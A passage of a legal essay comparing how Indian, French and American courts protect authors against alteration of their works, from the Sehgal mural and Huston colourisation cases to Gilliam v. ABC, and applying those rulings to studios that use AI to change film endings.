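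The judgment never took effect. On 7 August 1986, the day before Wad delivered it, the parties told him they had settled. The producers expressed regret and promised to remove Bhandari's name and her novel's title from the credits and from future publicity. In return she let them release the film as they liked. Counsel asked Wad to deliver his judgment anyway, because no court had yet interpreted section 57. He did so, but noted that his findings and directions had become "otiose". A later judge could reasonably treat them only as guidance.

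### Amar Nath Sehgal and the bronze mural

The Indian government commissioned Amar Nath Sehgal to make a mural for Vigyan Bhawan, its main convention hall in Delhi. According to Binny Kalra's *Copyright in the Courts* (2007), he received the commission in 1959 and finished the bronze, 40 feet high and 140 feet long, in 1962. He had assigned the copyright to the government in 1960. During a renovation in 1979, the government pulled the mural off the walls and put the remains in a storeroom, where some pieces disappeared, including the one with his name on it.

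Sehgal petitioned officials for years and sued in 1992. In May of that year Justice Jaspal Singh ordered the government not to damage the mural any further. The final ruling, *Amar Nath Sehgal v. Union of India*, came on 21 February 2005. The government argued that it owned the mural and that Sehgal had waited too long by suing 13 years after the removal. Justice Pradeep Nandrajog rejected both arguments, holding that Sehgal's moral rights had survived the assignment and that his suit was not too late because the government had acknowledged those rights in its letters.

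Whether destruction counts as harm was a harder question because, on the traditional view, nobody can think less of an artist over a work that no longer exists. Nandrajog held that destruction is the extreme form of mutilation, because it reduces the author's "creative corpus" and so damages the author's reputation. He took the phrase from an article on the dispute by the legal scholar Mira Sundara Rajan. In *Amar Nath Sehgal in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sundara Rajan (2025) gives the example of Emily Brontë, whose reputation would disappear with *Wuthering Heights*.

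Nandrajog also made an argument about heritage, relying on the international cultural heritage agreements that India has joined. He held that once a work has become a "modern national treasure", the author's right of integrity also protects the nation's culture. Sundara Rajan reads him as allowing a claim over such a work whether or not the artist's reputation has suffered. Such a claim is hard to reconcile with the wording in force since 1995, and Nandrajog did not need to go so far, because he had already found harm to Sehgal's reputation. The old wording still applied when the government took the mural down and when Sehgal sued, but Nandrajog did not settle which version governed the case.

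Kalra, whose firm represented Sehgal, thinks it mattered that the defendant was the government, which had a duty to protect the country's heritage that a private owner would not have. Kalra also doubts Sehgal would have won the same relief if nothing had remained of the mural, because the judge could see from the pieces how large the work had been.

Sehgal had claimed ₹50 lakh (5 million rupees). Nandrajog awarded him ₹5 lakh (about $12,000 at the time) with costs. He also ordered the government to return the remains within two weeks, transferred all rights in the mural to Sehgal, and declared him free to recreate and sell it. LexOrbis' *Indian Court Upholds the Moral Rights of the Author* (2005) points out that section 57 provides only for injunctions and damages, so the judge had added a remedy. The government did not comply at first, and appealed. Sehgal eventually gave up the damages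 in exchange for the mural.

### Raj Rewal and the limit of the right

Raj Rewal designed the Hall of Nations, a concrete exhibition hall that opened in Delhi in 1972. The state trade organisation that ran the site demolished the hall and his Nehru Pavilion to redevelop the grounds. Rewal sued in the Delhi High Court to make the government and the organisation rebuild both under his supervision. Justice Rajiv Sahai Endlaw dismissed the suit in *Raj Rewal vs Union of India* (2019).

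Endlaw gave three reasons. The Constitution protects the ownership of land, while copyright exists only by statute, so a court should not read section 57 as taking away a landowner's freedom to build unless Parliament has plainly said so. Another section of the Act lets owners reconstruct a building from its original plans, which would make little sense if they could not demolish it first. He also defined distortion as making a work look like something other than what its author created, and reasoned ("What I don't see, I don't judge") that a demolished building does not meet this definition because it can no longer be seen.

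The last reason contradicts *Sehgal*. Endlaw summarised that ruling but did not explain why it was wrong, and because each judge sat alone in the same court, neither ruling overrides the other. Divij Joshi, in BloombergQuint's *Copyright Law*, suggests confining Endlaw's decision to architecture. Endlaw's argument about land fits that reading, but his definition of distortion would also apply to a mural. The critic S. Nair reads Endlaw as finding that the rights of architect and landowner cannot coexist. That goes a little too far, because Endlaw would still let an architect stop an owner from altering a building and presenting the result as the architect's work.

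This part of the judgment is more useful for altered films than the outcome suggests. Endlaw compared the right of integrity to libel. He wrote that someone who deforms a work presents the author to the public "as the creator of a work not his own". People who see an altered building are unlikely to know that the architect did not make the change, and may blame the architect for it. If the owner has a good reason for the alteration, such as new planning rules, Endlaw thought the architect might be able to ask only that the owner stop attributing the altered building to the architect.

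### A screenwriter whose tragic ending AI reverses

Suppose a screenwriter's heroine dies at the end of a film. Ten years later, the studio uses AI to make a version in which she recovers, and releases it with the writer's name in the credits. As the author of the script, the writer can sue unless a valid waiver prevents it.

The writer must first show that the new ending distorts the script. The studio might reply that it changed only the film, but Wad rejected a similar argument from Kala Vikas, that section 57 covers only changes to a text, because the section also covers "visual and audio manifestations". The studio might also point out that Wad let the film-makers kill Bhandari's hero, but he thought the boy's death kept the novel's social problem in front of the audience. The heroine's recovery would take the tragedy out of the script. The studio also could not rely on the freedom Wad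 gave directors to adapt a novel for the screen, because the script has already become a film and nothing about the medium requires the heroine to live. The writer's case would be weaker if the death were a minor twist.

The writer must also prove harm to honour or reputation, which an author suing under the old wording could probably have avoided. The best argument available is Bhandari's, that viewers will assume the writer approved the new ending for money. Wad relied on her awards, the university courses that taught her novel and students' research papers on it. A screenwriter would want similar evidence, such as reviews that praised the original ending or posts that blame the writer for the new one. A little-known writer would find this harder, even if the change were just as drastic.

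A clear label weakens the claim because Wad worried that the public would wrongly believe the author had agreed to the changes, and Endlaw worried that it would wrongly believe the author had made them. If the studio states on the posters and in the opening titles that it made the ending with AI and that the writer took no part, few viewers will make either mistake. A label that mentions only AI helps the studio less, because viewers cannot tell from it whether the writer agreed, and a writing credit suggests that the writer did.

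The writer could also rely on honour. Endlaw thought Parliament used the word to protect the author's integrity as a human being, and an author might feel insulted by an ending even if nobody thinks they wrote it. But none of the three judges decided a case on honour alone, and a court would probably hesitate to ban a properly labelled film because it hurt the writer's feelings.

*Sehgal* would help the writer less. While the original film remains available, the writer's body of work is intact. If the studio withdrew the original everywhere, the writer could argue that the tragedy had disappeared like a demolished mural, but the studio would cite the Explanation about failing to display a work. The heritage argument, which Madhavi Divan made in Bar and Bench, is open only to the writers of classics, and a private studio does not have the government's duty to look after the nation's art. Sundara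 Rajan believes that the ruling could guide the regulation of AI, but her main concern is companies that train models on works without permission, which does not alter the works.

A writer who can show harm should ask for an injunction before the release. Wad thought money could not restore Bhandari's reputation once the public had seen the film, and his detailed orders suggest a judge could require the studio to cut the new scene or label it properly without banning the film. The studio would probably offer to remove the writer's name instead, as Kala Vikas did, which would be a bad outcome for a writer who is proud of the rest of the film. The studio could cite Endlaw's remark about attribution, but he was protecting landowners, whose rights he ranked above copyright because copyright is only statutory, and a studio's rights in its film are statutory too.

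After the release, damages may be the writer's only remedy. An award like the ₹5 lakh in Sehgal would do little to deter a studio, and section 57 does not mention a share of the profits, which section 55 gives to the copyright owner. The writer can still sue in a local court, because section 62 lets people enforce the Act where they live or work.

Section 63 also makes it a crime to knowingly infringe any right under the Act except an artist's right to a share of resale prices, so it seems to cover the right of integrity. The penalty is normally six months to three years in prison and a fine of ₹50,000 to ₹2 lakh. A studio that could reasonably argue its new ending was harmless could probably say that it had not knowingly infringed. The risk of prosecution would be more serious for a studio that kept selling the film after losing in court.

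## The Asphalt Jungle: a colourised film before the French courts

In France, a film's director and writers count as its authors. They can enforce their right of integrity without proving harm to their honour or reputation, and they cannot sign it away in advance. Aanand L. Rai would therefore have a much better claim in Paris than in Mumbai, if a French court would apply French law to an Indian film. The Cour de cassation, France's highest civil court, settled that question in 1991 in a dispute over computer colouring, an earlier way of altering old films cheaply.

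John Huston directed the black-and-white crime film *The Asphalt Jungle* in 1950 and wrote the script with Ben Maddow. According to Quimbee's *Huston v. Société Turner Entertainment*, a case brief for law students, his contract gave the studio all his copyrights in the film and left him no claim to authorship or moral rights. Turner Entertainment later acquired the film with the rest of the MGM library and made a colourised version. Huston had campaigned against colourisation. Speaking to Congress about the colouring of his *Maltese Falcon*, he said he had shot it in black and white just as a sculptor chooses clay, bronze or marble. He died in 1987.

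### The emergency orders of June 1988

La Cinq, a French television channel, planned to show the colourised version on 26 June 1988. Maddow and Huston's children, including the actress Anjelica Huston, went to court to stop the broadcast. France's culture minister summarised the first two rulings in a reply to a member of parliament (Assemblée nationale, *Question écrite n° 154*).

On 24 June the president of the Paris tribunal heard the case under an emergency procedure, in which a judge can prevent imminent damage but cannot decide the merits. The president left the difficult question of whether colouring harmed the film to a later court, but banned the broadcast because directors of black-and-white films take particular care over contrast and showing the coloured version could do "intolerable and irreparable" damage to those defending the film's integrity. The court of appeal upheld the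 ban the next day and was more critical of the colouring itself. It held that the heirs could properly argue that adding colour to a film conceived in black and white alters it, and that anyone who added colour without the express permission of the author or the heirs infringed their right.

La Cinq had offered to show the black-and-white version later the same evening and to host a debate on colouring, according to The Christian Science Monitor's editorial *The uncolorized truth* (1988), which supported the heirs. Viewers could have compared the two versions within hours, which is more than Eros offered audiences of *Raanjhanaa*, but the court still blocked the broadcast. In Paris, Rai's two weeks' notice would have been long enough to get such an order.

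### Who was the author?

The Paris tribunal ruled on the merits on 23 November 1988 and again stopped La Cinq from showing the film, as the Los Angeles Times' *First Off* reported. The judges reasoned that Turner might own *The Asphalt Jungle*, but nobody could maintain that Turner had directed it, and the moral rights belonged to the film's creators. The Directors Guild of America called the ruling a "tremendous victory for artists' rights", according to Deseret News' *from hollywood directors hail french ruling on colorization* (1988). The guild's members had no comparable right in the United States, where the studio is normally the author.

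The Paris court of appeal reversed the judgment on 6 July 1989 because of that American rule. According to Daverat's *Le droit moral de l'auteur*, a French university course, the judges applied American law to decide who the author was, so the producer was the author and Huston's heirs had no right to enforce. A French court can refuse to apply a foreign law that offends public order, meaning the basic principles of the French legal system, but the judges held that moral rights were not a matter of public order. They also thought they had no authority to disregard Huston's contract. La Cinq seems to have shown the coloured film after this ruling, since later accounts describe the damages as compensation for a broadcast.

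The Cour de cassation corrects errors of law rather than retrying cases, and if it quashes a judgment, it normally sends the case to a different court of appeal. According to *Authors and Exploitations in International Private Law*, the main question before it was whether Huston's heirs and Maddow were entitled to invoke the right of integrity at all, not whether colour harmed the film. On 28 May 1991 the court held that French law protects the integrity of a work wherever it first came out, and that the author acquires the moral right "by virtue of the sole fact of his creative effort", in the translation quoted in Caslon Analytics' *colorizations and circuses*. Huston had made the film, so in France he was an author, whatever American law or his contract provided.

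The court added that these rules were mandatory, so a judge must apply them directly to any work exploited in France without first asking which country's law governs. The judges of 1989 had asked that question, settled on American law, and then looked for a reason to depart from it. Some French lawyers thought the later ruling went rather far. Daverat titled his article on it "La totémisation du droit moral", the turning of moral rights into a totem.

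The courts still had to decide whether colouring breached the right. Turner argued that a coloured film is an adaptation, which a copyright owner may make, and that the black-and-white original was intact. The Versailles court of appeal disagreed on 19 December 1994. According to the law firm article on dandi.media, the court reasoned that colouring adds something foreign to the makers' aesthetic conception, so it modifies the existing film rather than creating a new work based on it. Huston could have used colour film in 1950, so black and white was a deliberate choice. Turner could not justify the change by showing that part of the public preferred colour.

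The heirs received 600,000 francs. According to Caslon Analytics, Turner paid about $74,000 plus costs and the broadcaster paid $37,000. Caslon attributes the award to the 1991 ruling, but that ruling only quashed the appeal judgment, so the Versailles court must have awarded the money. A studio today would hardly be troubled by these sums and would worry more about a ban just before release.

### How far French law protects foreign films

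The Cour de cassation had some precedent for its ruling. In 1959 Charlie Chaplin stopped the French distribution of a version of his silent film *The Kid* (1921) with an added musical soundtrack, and the Paris court of appeal held that a foreign author enjoys French protection. Chaplin had produced the film himself, so he did not face the American rule that worked against Huston's heirs. But the case helps anyone trying to protect a very old film, because Chaplin won even though he could not ordinarily have given *The Kid* a recorded soundtrack in 1921. That would help answer a studio that read the Versailles ruling narrowly and argued that a director who never had the option of colour or sound made no choice for anyone to respect.

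The Cour de cassation had already held in 1973 that a contract signed abroad could not override the rule that moral rights are inalienable, so the 1989 judges departed from its case law when they deferred to Huston's contract.

French statute law also gives foreign works unusually strong protection. Under Article L.111-4 of the Intellectual Property Code, France may refuse copyright protection to works first published in a country that does not adequately protect French ones. Even then, "neither the integrity nor the authorship of such works may be impaired", according to the English text reprinted in copyright.ru's *Зарубежное законодательство* ("Foreign legislation"). The 1991 ruling closely follows Article L.111-4. The article helped Huston's heirs because the United States joined the Berne Convention only in 1989, after they had sued.

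The Convention would not have stopped them. In *Aspects de droit international privé de la protection d'œuvres*, a study for WIPO, the American copyright scholar Jane Ginsburg (1998) explains that the drafters of the Convention's film provisions thought it so obvious that each country could decide whether producers were authors that they saw no need to write it down. She would generally prefer the country of origin to determine who first owns the copyright, because otherwise ownership changes by operation of law each time a work crosses a border, and a foreign distributor cannot be sure it bought the rights from the right person.

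This is a good argument about economic rights, but it helps Turner much less. Ginsburg accepts that the country where the work is exploited may limit the result on grounds of public order. She also quotes the German scholar Eugen Ulmer, who thought an American employer should count as the copyright owner in Germany but should not hold the author's moral right. Under Ulmer's rule, La Cinq would have had a valid licence but still needed the heirs' permission to show the film in colour.

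A studio might try to avoid French law by choosing Californian or Indian law in the contract. Generally, the law of the place of exploitation governs copyright questions, and the law the parties chose governs contract questions. Ginsburg and Sirinelli (2015), in *Private International Law Aspects of Authors' Contracts*, warn that the line between the two is controversial, and that a stronger party can use the choice of law to escape rules meant to protect authors. The 1991 ruling seems to prevent studios from avoiding the right of integrity in France this way.

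The French protection does not extend abroad, though, so American viewers could still legally watch the coloured *Asphalt Jungle*. Huston's heirs had to sue in the country where the film was shown, as did the heir of another Hollywood director, Fred Zinnemann. An Italian channel broadcast a coloured version of his 1944 film *The Seventh Cross* in 1996 and again soon after his death in 1997. His son sued, and in 2005 a Rome court banned further broadcasts, awarded damages and ordered the channel to destroy its coloured copies. Like the Versailles judges, the court relied on the fact that Zinnemann could have filmed in colour and chose not to.

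### A perpetual and inalienable right

Article L.121-1 of the Code gives authors a right to respect for their name, their authorship and their work. Unlike Article 6bis and India's section 57, it does not mention honour or reputation. The right is perpetual and passes to the author's heirs, who can enforce it long after the copyright has expired. A few weeks before the tribunal's judgment on Huston's film, the Paris court of appeal ruled against the publication of a portrait of the composer Liszt by the nineteenth-century artist Achille Devéria, with the bottom cut off and colours added.

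The same issue returned with AI in April 2026, when a gallery at a New York fair offered a colour version of Ansel Adams's 1941 photograph *Moonrise, Hernandez, New Mexico*, in an edition of ten labelled "A.I. Generated". Domus' *A gallery “improved” an Ansel Adams photo with AI* (2026) reports that this started a dispute with the trust that represents Adams's heirs. If the gallery brought the prints to a Paris fair, the heirs could rely on both the Devéria and the Huston rulings, whether or not copyright still protected the photograph.

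The right is also inalienable, so authors cannot sell it or give it up in advance. In the leading case, Didier Barbelivien and Gilbert Montagné had written the pop song "On va s'aimer" ("We're going to love each other") and signed a contract that let their publisher use it in advertising with any useful modification. The restaurant chain Flunch turned it into "On va fluncher". The Paris court of appeal held in 2000 that the writers could not complain about something they had authorised, but the Cour de cassation quashed that ruling in 2003. The next court of appeal asked the writers to prove that the change had infringed their right. The Cour de cassation quashed that ruling too, in 2006, because any modification of a work, however slight, infringes the author's right to respect for it.

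The Cour de cassation's *Cass. Civ. 2 avril 2009 n°08 10194* (2009) ended the dispute. The court held that an author cannot agree "in a prior and general way" to let the buyer decide what to add, remove or change. A clause in an Indian or American contract that lets the studio alter a film with any future technology is this kind of promise. The court's wording leaves room for specific consent, so a director who watched and approved a proposed AI ending would probably be bound by that approval.

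French courts have applied the right of integrity strictly to films, finding infringements when broadcasters shortened a film, displayed the channel's logo over the picture or inserted advertisements that the author had not authorised. They have found that even cropping a photograph can infringe the right. A company that uses AI to widen the frame of an old film for modern screens would have a weak case under these rulings.

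The courts do not apply the 2006 formula entirely literally. In 2024 the Cour de cassation accepted that a documentary could cut off the end of a musical phrase and add reverberation and sound effects without distorting the music. The same year a Paris court held that cuts and changes in a translation must be substantial to infringe the right of integrity. The right can also require the use of new technology. The singer Henri Salvador won a claim against a producer who had reissued his old recordings in very poor sound when remastering could have improved them. An AI tool that removes scratches and hiss from a film therefore probably does not infringe the right, and an author might be able to insist on its use.

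### The agreed final version

Article L.121-5, whose text is in French Business Law's *Article L121-5 of the French Intellectual Property Code*, sets additional rules for films. A film is complete when the director or, "éventuellement" ("where applicable"), the co-authors have agreed the final version with the producer. Nobody may destroy the master copy of that version, and adding, removing or changing any element requires the agreement of the same people. The producer must consult the director before moving the film to another type of medium for a new kind of exploitation.

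The difference between consent and consultation will matter for AI restoration. A studio preparing an old film for a high-resolution streaming service would like to call the process a transfer, which requires only consultation. That is fair if the software scans and cleans the negative. But if a model invents the pores on an actor's face or repaints a blurred background, the studio has changed elements of the film and needs consent.

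The article also prevents authors from exercising their moral rights until the film is finished. Julien Seri came up against this restriction in 2001. The producer Luc Besson had hired him to direct *Yamakasi* but dismissed him during filming, and another director completed it. *Copyright in respect of a Director Dismissed during Filming* (de Rocquigny, 2001) reports that Seri asked the Paris court of appeal to postpone the film's release, arguing that it was not complete because he was a joint screenwriter and had never agreed to the final version.

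The court refused on 3 April. It held that the agreement between Besson and the second director was enough to fix the final version, and that Seri had not shown any distortion of his work. It also thought that a delay of uncertain length could compromise the film's release, whereas Seri could still get compensation later. This was an urgent ruling, made while the main case was pending, and the judges declined to interpret "éventuellement".

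A producer could use the same approach with AI. A director who objects to generated scenes during editing cannot yet invoke the right of integrity, and their main power is to refuse to approve the final version. The producer may still be able to release the film by dismissing the director and agreeing on a final version with a replacement. Once a final version exists, the producer can no longer do this, because the article requires the consent of those who agreed on it. Eros could not now hire another director to approve a changed ending for the film Rai finished in 2013.

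It is less clear whether a French court would apply Article L.121-5 to a foreign film. The 1991 ruling made the general right of integrity mandatory, and Hollywood contracts often let the studio decide the final cut, so the director and producer may never have agreed on a version. The director of an American film would do better to rely on Article L.121-1, even if that meant defending a cut the studio had imposed.

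### Sequels, new stagings and freedom of expression

A studio's best arguments come from cases in which someone changed a story without touching the original work. In 2001 Plon published two novels by François Cérésa, *Cosette ou le temps des illusions* and *Marius ou le fugitif*, presented as sequels to Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*. One character who dies in Hugo's novel comes back to life. Pierre Hugo, an heir, sued, and a French writers' society joined him, asking for one euro.

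The Paris court of appeal ruled for Hugo's heirs in 2004. It held that Hugo would not have accepted a sequel by someone else and that *Les Misérables* was a finished monument of world literature. The Cour de cassation quashed this ruling in *Cass.civ . 1 30 janvier 2007 pourvoi n° 04 15543* (2007). Writing a sequel falls under the right of adaptation, which is an economic right. Once that right has expired, freedom of creation prevents the heirs from forbidding a sequel that respects the author's name and the integrity of the work. The merit of the original was irrelevant, and the appeal judges should have read the new novels and asked whether they altered Hugo's work or confused readers about who had written them.

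An AI ending differs from these novels because it replaces part of the film under the film's own title. But a studio that owns a film still in copyright already holds the adaptation right, so it could follow Plon's example and make a separate short film in which a dead hero turns out to have survived. If the publicity made clear who had made it, the original director would have trouble stopping it in France.

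Courts must also weigh moral rights against freedom of expression, which Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects. The Cour de cassation's *civ 1re 15 mai 2015 fs pb n 13 27391* (2015) concerned an artist who had used another person's photographs in his own works. The court of appeal had reasoned that the rights in a later work could not prevail over those in the work it drew on. The Cour de cassation objected because the lower court had not explained how it struck a fair balance between the two sides.

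The Cour de cassation applied this approach to a changed ending in 2017. Francis Poulenc's opera *Dialogues des Carmélites*, based on a work by Georges Bernanos, ends with nuns singing as they climb the scaffold, their voices falling silent one by one. In Dmitri Tcherniakov's Munich production, a woman pulls the sisters out of a smoke-filled hut and goes back in alone before it explodes. The heirs of Poulenc and Bernanos sued over a DVD of the production. In 2015 the Paris court of appeal found that Tcherniakov had distorted the spirit of the work by changing the scene that gave the opera its meaning.

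The Cour de cassation quashed the ruling. CMS's *Le dialogue des carmélites selon D. Tcherniakov*, a law firm's commentary, stresses how objective the court's test was. Because the staging had kept the dialogue and the music, the lower court could not find distortion. It had also failed to explain why a fair balance with the director's creative freedom justified a ban. In 2018 the Versailles court of appeal accepted that removing the collective death did not alter the meaning of the work.

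Eros's lawyers would cite this case first, since it let a director save characters who die in the original opera. The analogy is not very strong, though. An opera exists as a score and a text, so every production has to invent its own staging. A film-maker has already chosen the images, and the law treats each of them as part of the finished work. Theatre directors have gained a good deal of freedom since 1992, when a French judge stopped a production of *Waiting for Godot* with women in the leading roles. Film distributors have not clearly gained as much, though they can now ask for a balancing exercise that Turner did not get.

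### When the co-authors disagree

Huston's heirs and Maddow both opposed the colourised version, but a director might welcome an AI ending that the screenwriter hates. The outcome would then depend partly on how courts read the word "éventuellement" in Article L.121-5. In 2005 the Paris court of appeal held that a producer needed the agreement of authors other than the director only if the contract said so, because otherwise one of them could block everything. In 2021 it held that the producer must ask all the co-authors, including the author of an earlier work on which the film is based. Under the 2021 ruling, a novelist whose book became a film could veto a new ending that the director, screenwriter and studio all liked.

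The dissenting writer also has the general right of integrity. In 2018 the Cour de cassation held that a co-author may sue alone to defend moral rights if the court can identify that author's separate contribution. Otherwise the co-author must bring the others into the case, though they need not support the claim. A screenwriter can point to the script, but two co-directors would probably both have to be parties. Co-authors cannot use their rights to block the film, however. In 1991 a Paris court found that the co-writers of a screenplay based on a Boris Vian novel had abusively refused to let the film back into circulation.

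### An AI-made ending released in France

If Eros opened its altered *Raanjhanaa* in Paris, Rai, as director, and Himanshu Sharma, as screenwriter, would both count as authors. Rai's remark that the intellectual property belongs to Eros would do little to weaken his claim, because it concerns economic rights. A general waiver would not bind him.

Rai could easily show that the film was modified. Eros's label would help it against a complaint that viewers were misled about who made the ending. But the Hugo ruling treats alteration of the work as a separate ground from confusion over authorship, so the label would not answer a complaint about the alteration itself. Eros also could not rely much on its description of the new ending as an optional extra, given what happened to La Cinq's offer. It might argue that it had made an adaptation, but the Versailles ruling of 1994 makes that difficult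 when almost every shot comes from the original film.

Eros's remaining argument is freedom of creation, and it would help that, by its own account, people directed the work. *Intelligence artificielle générative*, a February 2025 position paper by the French film technicians' union SNTPCT, argues that something a machine makes without human intervention carries no moral rights, because a computer is not an author. A studio that left the ending to a model would have to explain whose creative freedom it was defending. Even with a human team, Eros would probably lose, because it could have told a new story about Kundan without replacing the end of Rai's film.

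The union's other demands mainly concern productions still being made. It wants to forbid producers from imposing generative AI on authors and technicians, which it regards as an attack on their moral right. It also wants to ban machine imitations of performers without their consent, except for private use or parody, and to discourage machine dubbing of foreign films through financial penalties in the state film-funding system.

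A Paris judge could ban the release in French cinemas and on streaming services operating in France, and award damages. Online copies would be harder to stop. In 1996, according to Ginsburg's study, a French court banned *Le Grand Secret*, a book by President Mitterrand's former doctor, and the owner of a provincial internet café then scanned a copy and put it online. He took it down when Mitterrand's family threatened him, but by then websites in the United States, Canada and Britain were carrying it.

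## Monty Python v. ABC: the American substitutes for a right of integrity

John Huston's heirs could sue in Paris over a colourised version of his film, but they had no comparable claim in the United States, which has no general right of integrity and treats the studio as a film's author. American creators who want to stop an alteration usually have to rely on copyright, trademark law or a contract. The comedy group Monty Python did so successfully in *Gilliam v. American Broadcasting Companies* (1976), which is probably as close as an American court has come to recognising a right of integrity for film and television.

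### What ABC cut

The group wrote *Monty Python's Flying Circus* for the BBC. Under their contract, the BBC could make minor changes to a script before recording, and larger ones if it feared a lawsuit or a scandal. It could not alter a programme after recording, and the group kept all rights the contract did not grant. The BBC nevertheless sold American rights to Time-Life Films on terms allowing cuts for commercials, censorship and time slots. In 1975 ABC arranged with Time-Life to show two 90-minute specials, each made up of three half-hour programmes.

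Monty Python's agent asked the BBC how ABC could show the programmes in full if commercials took up 24 of every 90 minutes. The BBC replied that ABC had firmly promised not to "segment" them. On 3 October 1975, ABC broadcast the first special with 24 minutes cut, about 27% of the material. ABC said some of the cuts removed offensive or obscene passages, but its editors also took out "hell" and "damn", although it had scheduled the specials for 11.30 p.m. The group saw a tape in late November and sued on 15 December to stop ABC from broadcasting the second special on the 26th.

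Judge Morris Lasker agreed that the cuts had deprived the programme of its "iconoclastic verve" and that money could not repair the damage. He still refused to stop the broadcast, which ABC had already advertised, but ordered the network to tell viewers that the group dissociated itself from the programme. An appeal panel suspended that order and let ABC say only that it had edited the show. The Paris judges gave less weight to the schedule when they banned La Cinq's broadcast two days before it was due to air.

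When the appeal court heard the case in April 1976, ABC had no repeat planned, so an injunction would do it little harm. The judges compared the cut and uncut versions of the second special and found that the editing had sometimes removed the climax of a sketch or an essential step in a story. They granted the injunction pending trial.

### A limited licence and a false credit

Judge Lumbard, who wrote the court's opinion, relied mainly on the group's copyright in its scripts. A recorded programme is an adaptation of its script, and the writers keep any rights in the script they have not given away. The BBC could not pass on a permission it did not have, so ABC's agreement with Time-Life was no defence. Courts already held that a licensee infringed copyright by using a work in the wrong medium or after the licence expired, and Lumbard applied the same reasoning to a licensee who showed a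 shortened version.

ABC argued that the BBC and the group were joint authors, which would have let the BBC license the editing without the group's consent. Lumbard thought joint authorship unlikely because the contract reserved so many rights to the group. He accepted that a licensee has a little latitude in presenting a work, but cutting 27% was far too much. If the group's contract had allowed editing after recording, the group would have lost on this point however badly ABC had cut the programmes.

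Lumbard also found that ABC had probably breached section 43(a) of the Lanham Act, the federal trademark statute, which forbids false descriptions of goods and services. ABC had presented a "mere caricature" of the group's talents as the group's own work. Lumbard quoted Martin Roeder's argument, in a 1940 article, that someone who deforms a work presents its author as "the creator of a work not his own". Justice Endlaw used the same words in Delhi in 2019. Lumbard acknowledged that American copyright law protected only economic rights, but he could not reconcile its purpose of encouraging people to create with leaving artists without a remedy when someone mutilates the work they depend on for a living.

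Judge Murray Gurfein agreed with the result but thought the court had read the Lanham Act, a trademark statute, too broadly. He considered ABC's credit accurate because the group had written everything that ABC showed. If viewers might think that the group had approved the cuts, a notice could correct the mistake, and the group would then have no further claim under the Act. On his view, a studio that clearly labels an AI-made ending has resolved the trademark problem, even if the director dislikes the ending.

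### Rights for painters but not for film-makers

When the United States joined the Berne Convention in 1989, Congress took the position that existing American law, including rulings like *Gilliam*, already satisfied Article 6bis. It then passed the Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990, which gives some artists a real right of integrity. They can prevent intentional changes that would harm their honour or reputation, as well as the destruction of a work of "recognized stature". In 2020 a federal appeals court upheld a $6.75 million award to graffiti artists whose murals a New York property developer had whitewashed.

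The Visual Artists Rights Act of 1990 covers only paintings, drawings, prints, sculptures and exhibition photographs that exist in a single copy or a signed and numbered edition of up to 200. It expressly excludes films, books, electronic publications and all works made for hire. Artists can also waive their right of integrity in a signed document that identifies the work and the permitted uses.

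A work is made for hire if an employee creates it as part of the job. A commissioned work also qualifies if it is for certain uses, including as part of a film, and both sides sign an agreement calling it a work made for hire. The employer or commissioner is its author from the start. This goes further than selling a copyright, because a screenwriter working for hire was never the author. For films made before 1978, courts applying the older statute usually reached the same result by presuming that whoever had ordered and paid for the work was its author.

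The Supreme Court narrowed the trademark claim in *Dastar v. Twentieth Century Fox* (2003). Fox had let its copyright lapse on a 1949 television series about the Second World War. Dastar bought tapes of the series, cut it to about half its length and sold it on video as its own product. Fox and its partners complained that Dastar was passing off their work as its own. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for a unanimous court, held that the "origin" of goods in section 43(a) means the company that produced the physical videos, not the author of their content. Otherwise, he wrote, trademark law would become "a species of mutant copyright law" without an expiry date. He added that allowing such claims would make the careful limits of the Visual Artists Rights Act pointless.

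*Dastar* did not overrule *Gilliam*, because it concerned a missing credit, whereas Monty Python complained of an unwanted one. But lower courts have often read *Dastar* broadly and rejected claims about authorship even when the work was still in copyright. Scalia left open a separate part of section 43(a), which covers advertising that misrepresents the nature or qualities of a product. A director could use it against a studio that advertised an AI-made ending as the one the director had always wanted, but not against a studio that advertised the ending truthfully.

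### Labels for altered films

Congress responded to the dispute over colourisation by requiring labels on some altered films rather than by protecting film-makers from the alterations. In 1987 the Copyright Office had decided that a coloured version of a black-and-white film could qualify for copyright as a derivative work, which gave companies like Turner another reason to make them. The National Film Preservation Act of 1988 set up the National Film Registry, to which the Librarian of Congress could add up to 25 culturally, historically or aesthetically significant films a year. Anyone distributing a coloured or otherwise materially altered version of a registered film had to state on a label that its director, screenwriter and other creators had taken no part in the alteration. Customary changes made to prepare a film for distribution or broadcast did not require a label.

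An AI-made ending would almost certainly have needed such a label, but only if the film was on the list. Huston's *The Maltese Falcon* was among the first 25 in 1989. *The Asphalt Jungle* joined in 2008, but Congress had dropped the labels when it renewed the Act in 1992. Film-makers then supported several bills, each called the Film Disclosure Act, that would have required a notice to viewers when a film's makers objected to a change, but none passed. The studios instead showed short notices of their own, such as the statement that a film had been formatted to fit the screen.

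### Home filters that skip scenes

Clean Flicks and similar companies made censored copies of Hollywood DVDs for American families who didn't want to see sex, swearing or violence. They bought an original disc for each copy and supplied the two together. In 2002 they sued 16 directors, including Steven Soderbergh, for a declaration that this was legal. The directors contested the suit, and the studios joined them. In *Clean Flicks of Colorado v. Soderbergh* (2006), Judge Richard Matsch held that the companies had infringed copyright by copying and distributing the films, even though a lawfully bought disc accompanied each edited one. He said that the law protects a creation "in the form in which it was created", which sounds like a right of integrity. But only the studios' claims succeeded, and he would have had no reason to stop a studio from selling censored discs itself.

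He also held that the edited films were not derivative works, because the companies had only removed material. A company that used AI to add material could hardly rely on that part of the ruling.

By then Congress had legalised a different kind of filter. ClearPlay sold a player that skipped scenes or muted words while the customer's own disc was running, and made no copy. The Family Movie Act of 2005 protects this model in section 110(11) of the Copyright Act. Judge Andrew Hurwitz (2017), in *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. VidAngel, Inc*, was the first appeal judge to interpret it. A filter is lawful under the section if it meets all these conditions:

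- A member of a private household makes the change or directs it, for private viewing at home.
- The filter makes sound or pictures "imperceptible", and does so only for limited portions of the film.
- It works while the film is playing in the household or during a transmission to it.
- The film plays from an authorised copy.
- The technology creates no fixed copy of the altered version.
- The maker of the filter has designed and marketed it for this use, at the direction of a member of the household.

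Congress also specified that making something imperceptible does not include adding sound or pictures "over or in place of existing content". A companion provision protects the filter's maker from trademark claims if a clear notice at the start of each showing tells viewers that the film differs from what the director or copyright holder intended.

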